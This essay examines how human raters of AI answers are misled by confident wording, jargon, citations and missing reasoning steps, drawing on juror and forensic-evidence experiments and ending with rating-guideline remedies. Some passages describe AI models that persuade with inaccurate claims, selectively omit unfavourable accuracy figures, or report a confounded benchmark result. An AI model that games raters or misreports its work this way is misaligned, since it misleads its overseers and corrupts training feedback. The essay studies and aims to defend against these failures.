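Removing a step increased error reports by 24 points over intact reasoning, while the other two errors each increased them by more than 50. Removing a step also reduced agreement and trust much less than the other errors did. People who missed the flaw, whichever of the three it was, trusted the system about as much as people who read intact reasoning.

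Invented details may be harder to catch in ordinary rating tasks than they were here, where participants could check the reasoning against the picture and the description. A rater who reads that an update slowed down a website often has nothing to check the claim against.

Confident wording reduced the share of cases in which participants reported errors from 50.4%, when the reasoning was hedged, to 40.5%, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. Missing steps were also the most common error in explanations that the researchers collected from six AI models.

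The experiment used moral questions without clear right answers, so it doesn't show how often a missing step leads people to accept a wrong answer. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state. People often leave out obvious steps, and a rater who penalised every omission would favour tedious answers.

AI checkers had the same weakness. The six models detected 30–68% of missing steps, compared with 70–94% of contradictions. Their performance depended heavily on the prompt. With a generic prompt, the checker detected 31% of missing steps and raised false alarms on 20% of intact chains. A prompt that described the possible kinds of error raised detection to 79% without increasing false alarms. A prompt that focused on omissions raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. Describing the errors therefore made the checker better at distinguishing incomplete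 chains from intact ones, while focusing on omissions mostly made it more likely to flag any chain.

### Reasoning shown to people who can't check it

Palod and colleagues could separate sensitivity from general trust because they used questions with known answers. They took maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged four right and four wrong AI answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The five groups of 25 people differed in what they saw besides the answer.

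| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

A reasoning trace is the text a model generates while working towards its answer. In the table, people who saw the full trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Their sensitivity was as high as that of people who saw arguments on both sides. These results don't support Palod and colleagues' description of the traces as persuasive but not informative. The explanation in favour is the clearest case of persuasion, because it raised acceptance of wrong answers as well as right ones.

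Each acceptance rate in these comparisons is based on about 100 judgements, so the difference between two gaps has a standard error of around 10 points. Even the largest improvement over showing nothing, 15 points, could be due to chance. The groups that saw reasoning still accepted about half of the wrong answers, so a rater in this position would supply many bad labels with or without the reasoning.

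Participants' ratings of helpfulness were a poor guide to whether they had judged an answer correctly. They rated the explanation in favour of the answer as helpful 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the full trace, although another model had written the explanation afterwards. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. The story model would predict this if a satisfying account makes people confident. The result is also a reason not to treat raters' helpfulness ratings as a measure of an explanation's accuracy.

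### Storytelling compared with dense factual claims

Storytelling isn't necessarily the best way for an AI model to persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, and most then discussed it with one of 19 language models. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. One contained only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, while others specified a strategy, such as storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, or facts and evidence.

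The prompt to use facts and evidence moved opinions most, by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.37 points, so the storytelling prompt can't have beaten it by more than that. Some prompts, including the appeal to moral values, did worse than the basic one.

Persuasion rose by about 0.3 points for each checkable claim a model made. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all their conditions.

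When models made more claims, the claims were often less accurate. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. A listener heard at least nine inaccurate claims with the facts-and-evidence prompt and about two with the others. A rater with one minute per item could not check most of the claims.

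The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling one model to make up information lowered its accuracy slightly further but did not make it significantly more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. A model may simply make more mistakes when it has to produce more facts.

These results don't refute the story model, because a fact-filled argument can arrange evidence into a causal account without using a story to persuade. The experiments measured changes in political attitudes. Participants didn't have to judge whether an answer was correct or which of two answers was better, so it remains an inference that raters would reward dense factual claims.

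In a part of the study that comes closer to RLHF, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict only how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. For the open-weight Llama models, choosing replies this way increased persuasion by 2.3 points from a baseline of 7.3, added about one checkable claim per conversation, and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The gain in persuasion was much smaller for commercial models, perhaps because their replies at each turn were too similar to offer much choice.

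## Expert testimony and signs of expertise

People who can't judge a claim can still judge the person making it. Courts normally invite jurors to do this by having expert witnesses describe their degrees, jobs and publications before they give an opinion. A chatbot has no degrees, but its answers can contain technical terms, citations and tidy headings, which readers associate with experts.

Psychologists distinguish two routes to persuasion. People on the central route examine the arguments, so good arguments persuade them more than bad ones, while people on the peripheral route rely on cues such as the speaker's credentials or fluency. People take the central route only when they are willing and able to examine the arguments. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, cite an experiment in which people heard a proposal for compulsory exams. Those with no stake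 in the matter agreed more when the proposal supposedly came from a prestigious commission than when it came from a high-school class, whereas those with a stake responded to the quality of the arguments. People also rely more on cues when they are short of time.

Jurors presumably want to reach the right verdict, so Cooper and colleagues focused on whether they can follow the evidence. Raters may lack both the motivation to judge correctly and the ability to follow the evidence, since they judge many items quickly and little depends on any one judgement.

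### Credentials and technical language

The 54 mock jurors in the experiment watched an hour-long video of a civil trial. A worker claimed that PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, had caused his cancer. His expert, a biochemist, either had degrees from prestigious universities and 45 published articles on cancer, or had degrees from obscure colleges and far fewer publications. He also spoke either plainly or in technical language, for example saying "liver disease" or "hepatomegaly". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical versions conveyed the same information. The defence's expert always had strong credentials and used technical language.

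| Plaintiff's expert | Found for the plaintiff | Average estimate that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Strong credentials, technical language | 91% | 96% |
| Modest credentials, technical language | 64% | 49% |
| Strong credentials, plain language | 64% | 53% |
| Modest credentials, plain language | 83% | 70% |

Credentials made an expert more persuasive only when the testimony was technical. When it was plain, the expert with weaker credentials did somewhat better, though that difference could be chance. The two-route theory predicts this pattern if technical language stops people from following the argument.

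The experiment is widely cited, but it was very small. In the technical versions, 11 of 12 people sided with the impressive expert and about 10 of 16 with the modest one. The paper reports a p-value of 0.001 for this difference, but an exact test on those counts gives about 0.18, so chance could easily explain it. The probability estimates also support the finding, and the gap there is much larger, but the measured size of the effect shouldn't be treated as precise.

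The impressive expert was more persuasive when he used technical language, which made him harder to understand. The technical language therefore seems to have done more than hide the content, and may have served as a second sign of expertise. The technical version of his testimony also named the publisher of a study that the plain version credited only to a scientist, so something like a citation might explain part of the effect. The modest expert gained nothing from technical language. If raters respond the same way, jargon will help a language model's answer most when the rater already thinks the model is competent.

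A comprehension quiz might not detect this problem. The mock jurors answered roughly seven of ten questions about the trial correctly, and their scores did not differ between the versions. They could remember what the expert had said without being able to evaluate it.

### Which flaws people notice

Relying on credentials would matter less if people also noticed when an expert's evidence was bad. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999), in *Reasoning about scientific evidence*, tested this with a hostile workplace case in which an expert described an experiment. The researchers varied the experiment's construct validity, meaning how well it measured what it was supposed to measure, and two cues: whether other scientists generally accepted the research and whether it resembled real life. The cues changed how valid people thought the testimony was, but construct validity did not. Cross-examination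 didn't make people more sensitive to quality.

McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) varied more familiar kinds of flaw in *Can jurors recognize missing control groups, confounds, and experimenter bias in psychological science?* The expert in their workplace case had studied how men behave towards a woman after seeing sexualised advertisements. In the sound version, some men saw other advertisements instead, and the woman who interviewed the men didn't know which kind each had seen.

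| Flaw in the study | Why it matters | Did people rate the evidence lower? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing control group: every man saw sexualised advertisements | Nobody can tell how the men would have behaved otherwise | Yes |
| Confound: a different woman interviewed each group | The men may have reacted to the woman, not the advertisements | No |
| Experimenter bias: the interviewer knew what each man had seen | Her expectations may have changed how she behaved | No |

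Even the missing control group, which lowered ratings of the evidence and the expert, didn't change verdicts. People also don't reliably notice this flaw. In an earlier experiment by McAuliff and Kovera, only people who enjoy demanding thought responded to it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* lists missing control groups among the flaws that jurors overlook.

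These results look different from those of Park and colleagues, whose participants found a missing step in an AI model's reasoning harder to notice than a contradiction. Here the only flaw people noticed was an omission. Perhaps more people have learned to ask what a result is being compared with than to ask who conducted the interviews.

Legal professionals did no better. The article describes an experiment in which judges were about as likely to admit a flawed study as a sound one. Lawyers who read the same materials were sceptical whatever the study's quality. They questioned the design of the sound version as often as that of the flawed ones, and 95% intended to ask the judge to exclude the testimony.

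AI answers can contain the same flaws. A coding agent might report that its change made a program 30% faster after timing the old version on a busy machine and the new one on an idle machine. A rater could miss this confound even if the report described both machines, because noticing it depends on knowing why the difference matters.

### How much weight a claimed match carries

Forensic examiners compare a mark from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint, with a sample from a suspect and say whether the two match. The judgement is partly subjective, and jurors can't repeat it. This puts jurors in much the same position as a rater who reads a model's conclusion but can't reproduce the work behind it.

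In *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, Garrett and Mitchell (2013) gave 1,252 people online a short description of an armed robbery by a masked man. The police had arrested someone nearby. Most participants also read one of 15 versions of a fingerprint examiner's testimony. Participants then rated how likely it was that the defendant was the robber, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), with 4 meaning even odds.

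| Fingerprint testimony | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 3.16 |
| A simple statement that the prints match | 4.38 |
| A match, with claims of near certainty or scientific rigour | 4.45 |
| A match, but the print could have come from someone else | 3.50 |
| Inconclusive | 3.03 |

Exaggeration gained the examiner almost nothing. Testimony that put the chance of two people sharing a fingerprint at one in 10 to the 86th power scored 4.57, while testimony that the prints "matched" scored 4.54. *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence* similarly reports that people gave less weight to a weaker but better-justified conclusion, and that very strong wording added nothing to an ordinary claim of a match.

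When a fingerprint examiner admitted that the print could have come from someone else, this removed about 70% of the effect of a simple match. Any fingerprint comparison can be wrong, so a juror who understood this would learn little from the admission. People seem to have taken a routine caveat as a warning about this particular print. In a second study, the admission weakened the testimony less when the examiner also explained how fingerprint comparison works.

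*Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018) describes mock trials that Nicholas Schweitzer ran with videotaped testimony and group deliberation. Conceding possible error made jurors value bite-mark evidence less but find fingerprint evidence more credible. Schweitzer attributes the difference to people already trusting fingerprints more. It's hard to say which result would apply to an AI answer that admits possible error, since raters may trust a model on some subjects and not on others.

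If Garrett and Mitchell's results carry over to raters, a model in training would gain more reward by removing caveats than by adding superlatives. A developer who checked only for extravagant claims of certainty would miss most of the change in the model's answers.

Jurors also give weight to an examiner's experience. Koehler, Schweitzer and colleagues (2016), in *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness*, found that the examiner's background and experience greatly affected how strong people thought forensic evidence was, while the sophistication of the technology had no effect. Whether the method had been scientifically tested mattered in an online experiment but not in a realistic jury simulation. Martin and Moore report that experience mattered more than validation, although it did not seem to affect verdicts. Schweitzer worked on both projects, so the two reports may not be independent.

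Experience is a poor substitute for testing when people don't find out about their mistakes. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) points out that forensic examiners get little regular feedback, because the truth about a case is usually unknown and a false match may not come to light for years, if ever.

Even so, jurors are sometimes sceptical of experts. Garrett and Mitchell also asked how likely it was that the defendant had left the print. After hearing an unqualified match, participants put the probability at about 64% on average, even though around 93% of them believed that everyone's fingerprints are unique. They discounted the examiner's certainty considerably, but they lacked information about how far to discount it.

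### Disclosing measured error rates

One remedy is to give people that information. Some laboratories test their examiners on prints whose true source is known. Mitchell and Garrett (2019), in *The impact of proficiency testing information and error aversions*, told a nationally representative sample of American adults how a fingerprint examiner had scored on such a test. People gave more weight to an examiner with a better score, and their judgements of guilt changed accordingly. People handled the scores better than they handled the flawed studies, probably because a test score is easy to interpret.

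They did not, however, distinguish between kinds of error. An invented example shows why they should have. Two examiners each judge 50 pairs of prints that match and 50 that don't, and each makes 10 mistakes. The first wrongly declares 10 matches, so only 50 of their 60 declared matches (83%) are right. The second misses 10 matches but never declares a false one, so all 40 of their declared matches are right. Both are right 90% of the time, but a declared match from the second examiner is much better evidence that the prints match.

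An AI model that reviews computer code has the same problem. A single accuracy figure could fail to show whether its errors are missed bugs or false alarms. Raters would need to know both how often code the model passed was faulty and how often code it rejected was fine.

Mitchell and Garrett also found that people who heard nothing about an examiner's proficiency gave the testimony about as much weight as people who heard of a high score, so a poor examiner can gain by not disclosing their proficiency. In *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Science Evidence* (2020), Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett tested disclosure in two experiments with about 1,400 people each. The examiner had made either no mistakes or six in the past year's blind tests, in which examiners don't know that a case is a test. In other versions, the examiner claimed high proficiency without proof or did not mention proficiency. Six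 mistakes reduced convictions in both experiments, but 65% of participants in one and 71% in the other still convicted. A perfect record led to more convictions than not mentioning proficiency in only one of the experiments.

Crozier and colleagues warn that laboratories could benefit by disclosing only good scores. Training could produce the same selective disclosure in a language model without anyone intending it. If the model sometimes mentioned its accuracy, and raters rewarded this only when the figure was high, it would learn to omit low figures. The rating form should therefore show the figure for every answer, so that the model can't influence whether raters see it.

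The figure also has to come from a realistic test. In *The Proficiency of Experts* (2018), Garrett and Mitchell argue that testing is the only objective way to assess experts who rely on subjective judgement, and that courts should demand it. But in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026), Scurich and Albright caution that the value of a score depends on how the test was designed and marked. They discuss a recent test of firearms examiners that produced a false-positive rate of nearly 20%, where an easier test could have produced a reassuringly low one.

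One way to measure errors in everyday work is to hide items with known answers in it. Under the filler-control method, an examiner sees the suspect's print alongside several "fillers" from people known to be innocent. Choosing a filler exposes a mistake that would otherwise go unnoticed. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* tested the method on 347 students acting as examiners. When the suspect's print did not match, the students wrongly picked it in 13% of their judgements, compared with 36% under the standard procedure. But they also picked it less often when it did match, 39% of the time instead of 68%. Because the extra prints made the task harder, the students were also more overconfident when they declared a match, even though they learned at once whenever they chose a filler.

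Developers can avoid that drawback by adding questions with known answers to the ordinary ones, instead of putting decoys beside each answer. This works only if the added questions are as hard as the rest and the model can't recognise them.

### Jargon, citations and length in AI answers

Researchers noticed early that style could outweigh accuracy in judgements of AI answers. For *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed machine-generated answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Raters have to know or check the facts to spot a factual error, but anyone can notice a short answer or bad grammar. Wu and Aji then tried collecting separate ratings for accuracy and other qualities. This improved the language models' judgements of accuracy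 but made no significant difference to the crowdworkers', perhaps because the crowdworkers couldn't tell what was accurate.

The models of 2023 made more obvious mistakes than current ones, so the study is mainly of historical interest. More recently, *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users who compared answers from two chatbots that search the web. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. The votes come from ordinary use, not an experiment that added citations at random, so answers with many citations may also have been better in other ways, though irrelevant citations should not count in their favour.

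The evidence on jargon is weaker, since raters in the data Bharadwaj and colleagues examined favoured it only slightly. Their preference for lists was much clearer. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a well-organised answer is easier to use, but raters go wrong when they take good organisation as a sign that the content is right.

A doctorate takes years of work to earn, and opposing lawyers can check whether a witness has one, so it is some evidence of ability, even if mock jurors give it too much weight. By contrast, a language model can add technical terms or another citation in a fraction of a second, whether or not its answer is correct.

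Training can also remove any information a rater could get from a cue that is easy to produce, as it can with expressions of certainty. The presence of citations helps a rater judge an answer when right answers include them more often than wrong ones, but not once the model adds them to every answer.

Unlike jargon, citations can be opened and checked by a rater. Checking a few at random takes much less time than checking them all. If three of an answer's ten citations fail to support its claims, opening one has a 30% chance of exposing a bad citation and opening two has a 53% chance. Raters would have to report what they found on the rating form, because a citation that nobody opens works the same way as a credential. Developers could also hide such cues, but without the citation, raters couldn't use it to check the claim.

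### Matching raters to the subject

Another remedy is to choose raters who know the subject well enough to take the central route. Some developers already do this. For HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, the people who judged answers to scientific questions needed degrees.

*How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) compares experts with lay people, although it doesn't cover AI answers. About 180 people with doctorates and 180 without read fictional criminal cases, each with a summary of a study suggesting that a witness's memory might be unreliable. Participants rated their confidence in the study and the suspect's guilt, both out of 100.

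Doctorate holders and lay people both trusted a study with about 1,000 participants more than one with about 10. The difference was 27 and 23 points in the two experiments with doctorate holders, and 16 and 10 points in the two with lay people. Doctorate holders also had more confidence in replications and in meta-analyses, which combine many studies, than in a single original study. Lay people did not, even though everyone had read definitions of these terms and answered questions about them correctly. Neither group trusted a study more when the researchers had registered their plans in advance.

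The doctorate holders therefore appear more sensitive to the quality of evidence. However, the researchers analysed the groups separately, and the groups differed in age and perhaps in other ways. The bigger problem for developers is that neither group's judgements of guilt changed reliably with the quality of the study. If expert raters noticed that an answer relied on weak research but still chose it, the preference data would not reflect their expertise.

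Professional standing also doesn't make someone good at evaluating every kind of evidence. Judges and lawyers know the law, but the flaws they missed were in research design. *Making Science Clear in Court* mentions earlier research in which advanced psychology students evaluated statistics and research methods much better than advanced law students did. For an answer about a drug trial, a statistician might therefore be a better rater than a doctor, or the developer might need both.

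Experts cost more than lay raters, so a developer has to decide which items need them. Suppose, as an invented example, that an expert costs five times as much as a lay rater and picks the better of two answers 60% of the time. A majority of 25 independent experts would be right about 85% of the time. For the same money, the developer could hire 125 independent lay raters. If each is right 55% of the time, their majority will be right about 87% of the time, and the experts aren't worth the extra money. But if the worse answer looks more expert and each lay rater is right only 45% of the time, their majority will be right about 13% of the time. Experts are therefore worth paying for when signs of expertise lead most lay raters to the wrong answer, even if the experts are only moderately accurate.

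To find those items, a developer needs answers of known quality, and can use the same answers to select raters. Hiring people because they have doctorates relies on the same cue as Cooper's mock jurors did, whereas a proficiency test would measure what the raters can do. Such a test should include sound answers as well as flawed ones, because the lawyers who objected to every study would have passed a test that contained only flawed studies. It should also include flaws like the confound in the coding agent's report, which raters can read about in plain words and still not recognise.

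## Instructions, warnings and training for jurors and raters

Developers who can't replace their raters can still tell them what to ignore and what to look for, as judges do with jurors. Experiments show that warning jurors can change verdicts a great deal without making them more accurate.

### Orders to disregard evidence

When jurors hear evidence that the law doesn't allow them to use, the judge usually orders them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it supported, and the judge's order did not reliably undo the shift. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* points out that appeals courts still treat the order as an adequate safeguard.

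Whether jurors comply depends partly on the reason they are given. Kassin and Sommers (1997) gave 81 people a summary of a murder trial with weak evidence. Three of the four versions added a wiretapped phone call that incriminated the defendant.

| Wiretap | Convicted |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 24% |
| Admitted as evidence | 79% |
| Excluded because it was barely audible | 24% |
| Excluded because the police obtained it illegally | 55% |

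These percentages are rough, since each version had about 20 people. But the jurors seem to have cared more about reaching the correct verdict than about following the rules. An incriminating call is informative even if the police broke the law to record it. A recording that nobody can make out is poor evidence anyway, so jurors may not have had to suppress anything to ignore it.

Rating guidelines contain similar orders, for example to ignore an answer's length. If raters behave like these jurors, they will comply better with a guideline that explains that longer answers are no more accurate than with one that only forbids them to consider length. Some features may be hard to ignore even with a good reason. In other experiments, mock jurors managed to disregard neutral evidence but not unusual evidence.

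### How people correct for a bias

The flexible correction model, which Wegener and colleagues (2000) applied to jury instructions, explains why a warning can have too little effect or too much. People correct a judgement only if they notice that something may have biased it and care enough to make the effort. They then adjust in the opposite direction by as much as they believe the bias moved them, so a wrong belief about its size or direction leads to a wrong correction.

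Suppose an excluded confession raised two jurors' estimates of guilt from 50% to 60%. One thinks it added 30 points, subtracts 30 and ends at 30%, further from 50% than before. The other doesn't notice any influence and stays at 60%. Some mock jurors do overcorrect, trying so hard to ignore prejudicial evidence that they start to favour the defendant.

A warning can get people to notice a bias and want to correct it, but it rarely specifies how large the bias is. A rater who reads "beware of confident answers" doesn't know whether to discount confidence slightly or treat it as a sign of error.

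### New Jersey's eyewitness instruction

In *New Jersey v. Henderson* (2011), the New Jersey Supreme Court decided that jurors may not be able to evaluate eyewitness evidence without help. The following year the state introduced the Henderson instruction, a long text for judges to read aloud to jurors. It explains that memory does not work like a video recording and describes many things that can make an identification less reliable, including stress, poor lighting, a visible weapon and a line-up run by an officer who knows which person is the suspect. It also warns that a witness's confidence is generally an unreliable sign of accuracy.

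In *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) tested the Henderson instruction on 335 people recruited online. They watched a video of a trial for the murder of a shop cashier, in which the case depended on one eyewitness. In the version with a strong identification, the witness chose from eight photographs, the officer did not know which one showed the suspect, and the witness was told that the culprit might not be among them. In the weak version, the witness chose from only five photographs, and the officer knew which one showed the suspect and confirmed the witness's choice afterwards. The judge read either the Henderson instruction or a shorter one modelled on Florida's, which asked general questions such as whether the witness seemed to have an accurate memory.

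After the Florida instruction, 23% convicted in the weak case and 26% in the strong one. After the Henderson instruction, the rates were 9% and 12%. The Henderson instruction therefore reduced convictions by 14 points whether the police had run the line-up well or badly. It made participants more sceptical, but there was no sign that it made them more sensitive to the quality of the line-up. Each group had only 80 to 88 people, so the experiment could have missed a ten-point increase in the gap between the cases. Participants in every group rated their understanding of the judge above 5.5 out of 6 on average, so their ratings did not reveal the problem.

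Papailiou and colleagues suggest several explanations. The instruction includes a warning that high stress impairs memory but no guidance on how much stress counts as high. This can't fully explain the result, because the instruction does specify at least six photographs and the weak line-up had five. The instruction also took about 15 minutes to read, compared with 5 for the Florida version, and the length alone may have made jurors worry about eyewitnesses. Or jurors may have assumed that a judge wouldn't spend 15 minutes on the dangers of eyewitness testimony unless something was wrong with this witness.

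If that last explanation is right, raters may take a warning about false confidence beside some answers on a rating form as a hint that those answers are wrong. Papailiou and colleagues propose using this effect deliberately, by letting judges leave out the parts of the instruction about procedures the police carried out properly. A developer could likewise show a warning only beside suspicious answers, but then the labels would depend on how those answers were picked out.

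### Measuring sensitivity separately

A gap in percentage points is a poor measure of sensitivity when few people convict, because there is little room for a gap. Hicks describes an alternative from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that jurors place each case on a scale of apparent guilt and convict if it lies above a threshold. Scepticism raises the threshold. Greater sensitivity moves the strong and weak cases further apart on the scale. The distance between them, in standard deviations, is

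d′ = z(conviction rate in the strong case) − z(conviction rate in the weak case)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Hicks defines d′ for guilty and innocent defendants, but the same calculation works for strong and weak cases. The table applies it to the experiment on the Henderson instruction and to two earlier ones that Papailiou and colleagues review. The cases differed, so d′ is comparable only within each experiment.

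| Experiment | What jurors received | Weak case | Strong case | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greene | No eyewitness instruction | 3% | 41% | 1.7 |
| Greene | Telfaire instruction | 3% | 7% | 0.4 |
| Papailiou and colleagues | Florida instruction | 23% | 26% | 0.1 |
| Papailiou and colleagues | Henderson instruction | 9% | 12% | 0.2 |
| Pawlenko and colleagues | Standard instructions | about 30% | about 30% | about 0 |
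| Pawlenko and colleagues | Teaching slides | 16% | 55% | 1.1 |

The Telfaire instruction, an older warning named after a 1972 case, lists factors for jurors to consider, such as how long the witness saw the offender, but doesn't explain how these factors affect memory. In Greene's experiment, it nearly eliminated convictions, even in the strong case.

Fiona Leverick, in *Jury Instructions on Eyewitness Identification Evidence*, argues that experiments like this one don't justify the common view that instructions fail. Greene's case involved a bottle thrown in a bar, and even in the strong version the only witness said that the defendant "might have done so", so jurors were right to become sceptical of that evidence. Her objection may also apply to the Henderson experiment, since 74% of people who heard the Florida instruction acquitted even when the line-up was well run. They may have thought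 that one eyewitness was not enough for a murder conviction.

The teaching slides worked much better. Pawlenko and colleagues showed students 24 slides about what makes an identification reliable before they read a murder case. The slides increased convictions in the strong case and reduced them in the weak one, which a general increase in scepticism can't explain. Papailiou and colleagues note that the slides seemed to come from the researchers, so students had no reason to treat them as a judge's comment on this witness.

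### Shorter and more specific instructions

The original Henderson instruction also did poorly in later tests. Dillon, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Henderson Instructions*, tested it on 468 people and found that it made jurors more sceptical of the identification but did not change their verdicts. Jones (2015), in *Sensitizing Jurors to Factors Influencing the Accuracy*, revised the instruction by shortening it, making it general instead of tailoring it to the case, and adding prompts about how each factor affects accuracy. The teaching slides had all of these features. Jones and Penrod (2018), in *Improving the effectiveness of the Henderson instruction safeguard against unreliable eyewitness identification*, report that the revised version made people more sensitive to how well the witness had been able to see, while the original had no effect.

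It isn't clear whether people should also assess the evidence before they decide on a verdict. In Jones's experiment the order made no difference. But *Eyewitness Identification Jury Instructions* reports that mock jurors were most sensitive when they received instructions on all the eyewitness factors and evaluated the evidence before giving a verdict.

Other researchers have had success with a single piece of advice. A witness's certainty at the first line-up is much more informative than certainty in court. Garrett, Crozier and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitizing jurors to eyewitness confidence using "reason-based" judicial instructions*, had judges say this briefly and explain why. In their second experiment, with 2,911 people, jurors were better at telling apart witnesses who had been sure at the line-up and witnesses who hadn't. The instruction worked best when it told jurors what they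 should consider. Lockamyeir, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Keep it simple*, also found that part of the Henderson instruction helped people discount confidence expressed in court.

A specific warning also worked in an experiment by Paterson and colleagues that Leverick describes. One witness to a dangerous driving incident mentioned the driver's phone only after talking to another witness. Mock jurors who were told that discussion between witnesses can affect memory, as well as given a general warning about eyewitnesses, were less inclined to believe this witness than those given only the general warning. The specific warning didn't reduce belief in the other witness, who had mentioned the phone from the start. It also didn't change jurors' views of the driver's guilt. The 80 participants were all students reading a transcript.

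Garrett's and Paterson's instructions each named one misleading sign and pointed jurors to a better one they could easily observe. A rating guideline could do the same: "Ignore how certain the answer sounds, because the model also sounds certain when it is wrong. Instead, open the source for the answer's main claim." Nobody has tested whether raters would respond to such a guideline as jurors did to the instructions.

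Long guidelines may fail because people don't take them in. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* reports an experiment in which the judge's warning had no effect. Only 6.5% of participants mentioned it when they summarised the judge's instructions, and 25% did not remember it when asked directly. Leverick cites a study in an English court in which 68% of jurors thought they had understood an instruction on self-defence but only 31% had. She recommends giving jurors written instructions, and rating guidelines are already written.

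Even a good instruction may not help with small flaws. Jones, Bergold and Penrod varied eight eyewitness factors one at a time in two experiments, and none affected jurors' judgements, with or without instructions. Instructions helped only when the researchers combined several factors to create very good or very poor identifications. This result is worrying for developers because a wrong AI answer may contain only one flaw.

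### Tests with real eyewitnesses

In most of these experiments, the researchers used findings about memory to decide in advance which testimony deserved belief. Two used real witnesses, so the researchers knew whether each identification was correct and could measure the jurors' accuracy directly.

Skalon and Beaudry (2020), in *The effectiveness of judicial instructions on eyewitness evidence*, showed each of 232 people the recorded identification and testimony of one of 16 witnesses. Without suggestive police procedures, people believed accurate witnesses more than inaccurate ones. Suggestive procedures made them worse at telling the two apart, and the standard instruction from the Australian state of Victoria didn't restore that ability. People who saw a suggestive procedure were more willing to believe the witness if they had read the instruction.

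Martire and Kemp, whose experiment Leverick reviews, had witnesses watch a filmed robbery, choose from a line-up and give evidence. Mock jurors judged 63.6% of the identifications correctly, and neither an instruction nor an expert significantly improved on this. Leverick objects that the witnesses all had the same view of the robber, so jurors couldn't use the instruction to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones and had only the witness's confidence and manner to judge by. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of courtroom instructions, but it makes the experiment more relevant to raters. A rater who can't check an answer may also have little to go on except how it is written, and an instruction can't direct the rater to useful information that the answer doesn't contain.

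### Experts who explain the research

Courts can also let a psychologist explain the research on eyewitnesses. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* describes a review of the experiments published before 1995. Expert testimony made jurors more sceptical in 10 of 12 experiments, but more sensitive in only two of the eight that could measure sensitivity. In one experiment with a better result, jurors who heard an expert paid more attention to the viewing conditions and relied less on the witness's confidence.

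The New Jersey court hoped that the Henderson instruction would reduce the need for experts. *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony* (Jones, Bergold and colleagues, 2017) tested both on 452 participants, using 20 versions of a videotaped trial. The instruction didn't affect verdicts, while the expert reduced convictions whether the identification was good or bad. Jurors responded to the quality of the police procedures without either safeguard, but neither safeguard made them respond to how well the witness could see.

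Simple advice from an expert may work better than a lecture. In the last of Lockamyeir's three experiments, short directives from an expert on eyewitness identification helped people more than the partial Henderson instruction did. A developer could have a specialist write one or two sentences of advice for each type of task, such as what raters should look for first in a statistical claim.

### What a warning does to preference data

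The kind of scepticism the Henderson instruction produced could determine whether a defendant goes to prison, but it would barely change preference data, because raters would lower both answers' scores by similar amounts.

A warning about confident answers changes the labels. In the earlier invented example of a hard question, correctness added 0.3 to an answer's score and a confident tone added 0.4. The table shows how often raters would choose the right answer if a warning made them subtract a fixed amount from every confident answer's score.

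| Pair | No warning | Subtract 0.4 | Subtract 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged right answer, confident wrong answer | 48% | 57% | 67% |
| Confident right answer, hedged wrong answer | 67% | 57% | 48% |

If both kinds of pair are equally common, the raters are right about 57% of the time in every column. The warning reduces mistakes on one kind of pair but adds about as many on the other.

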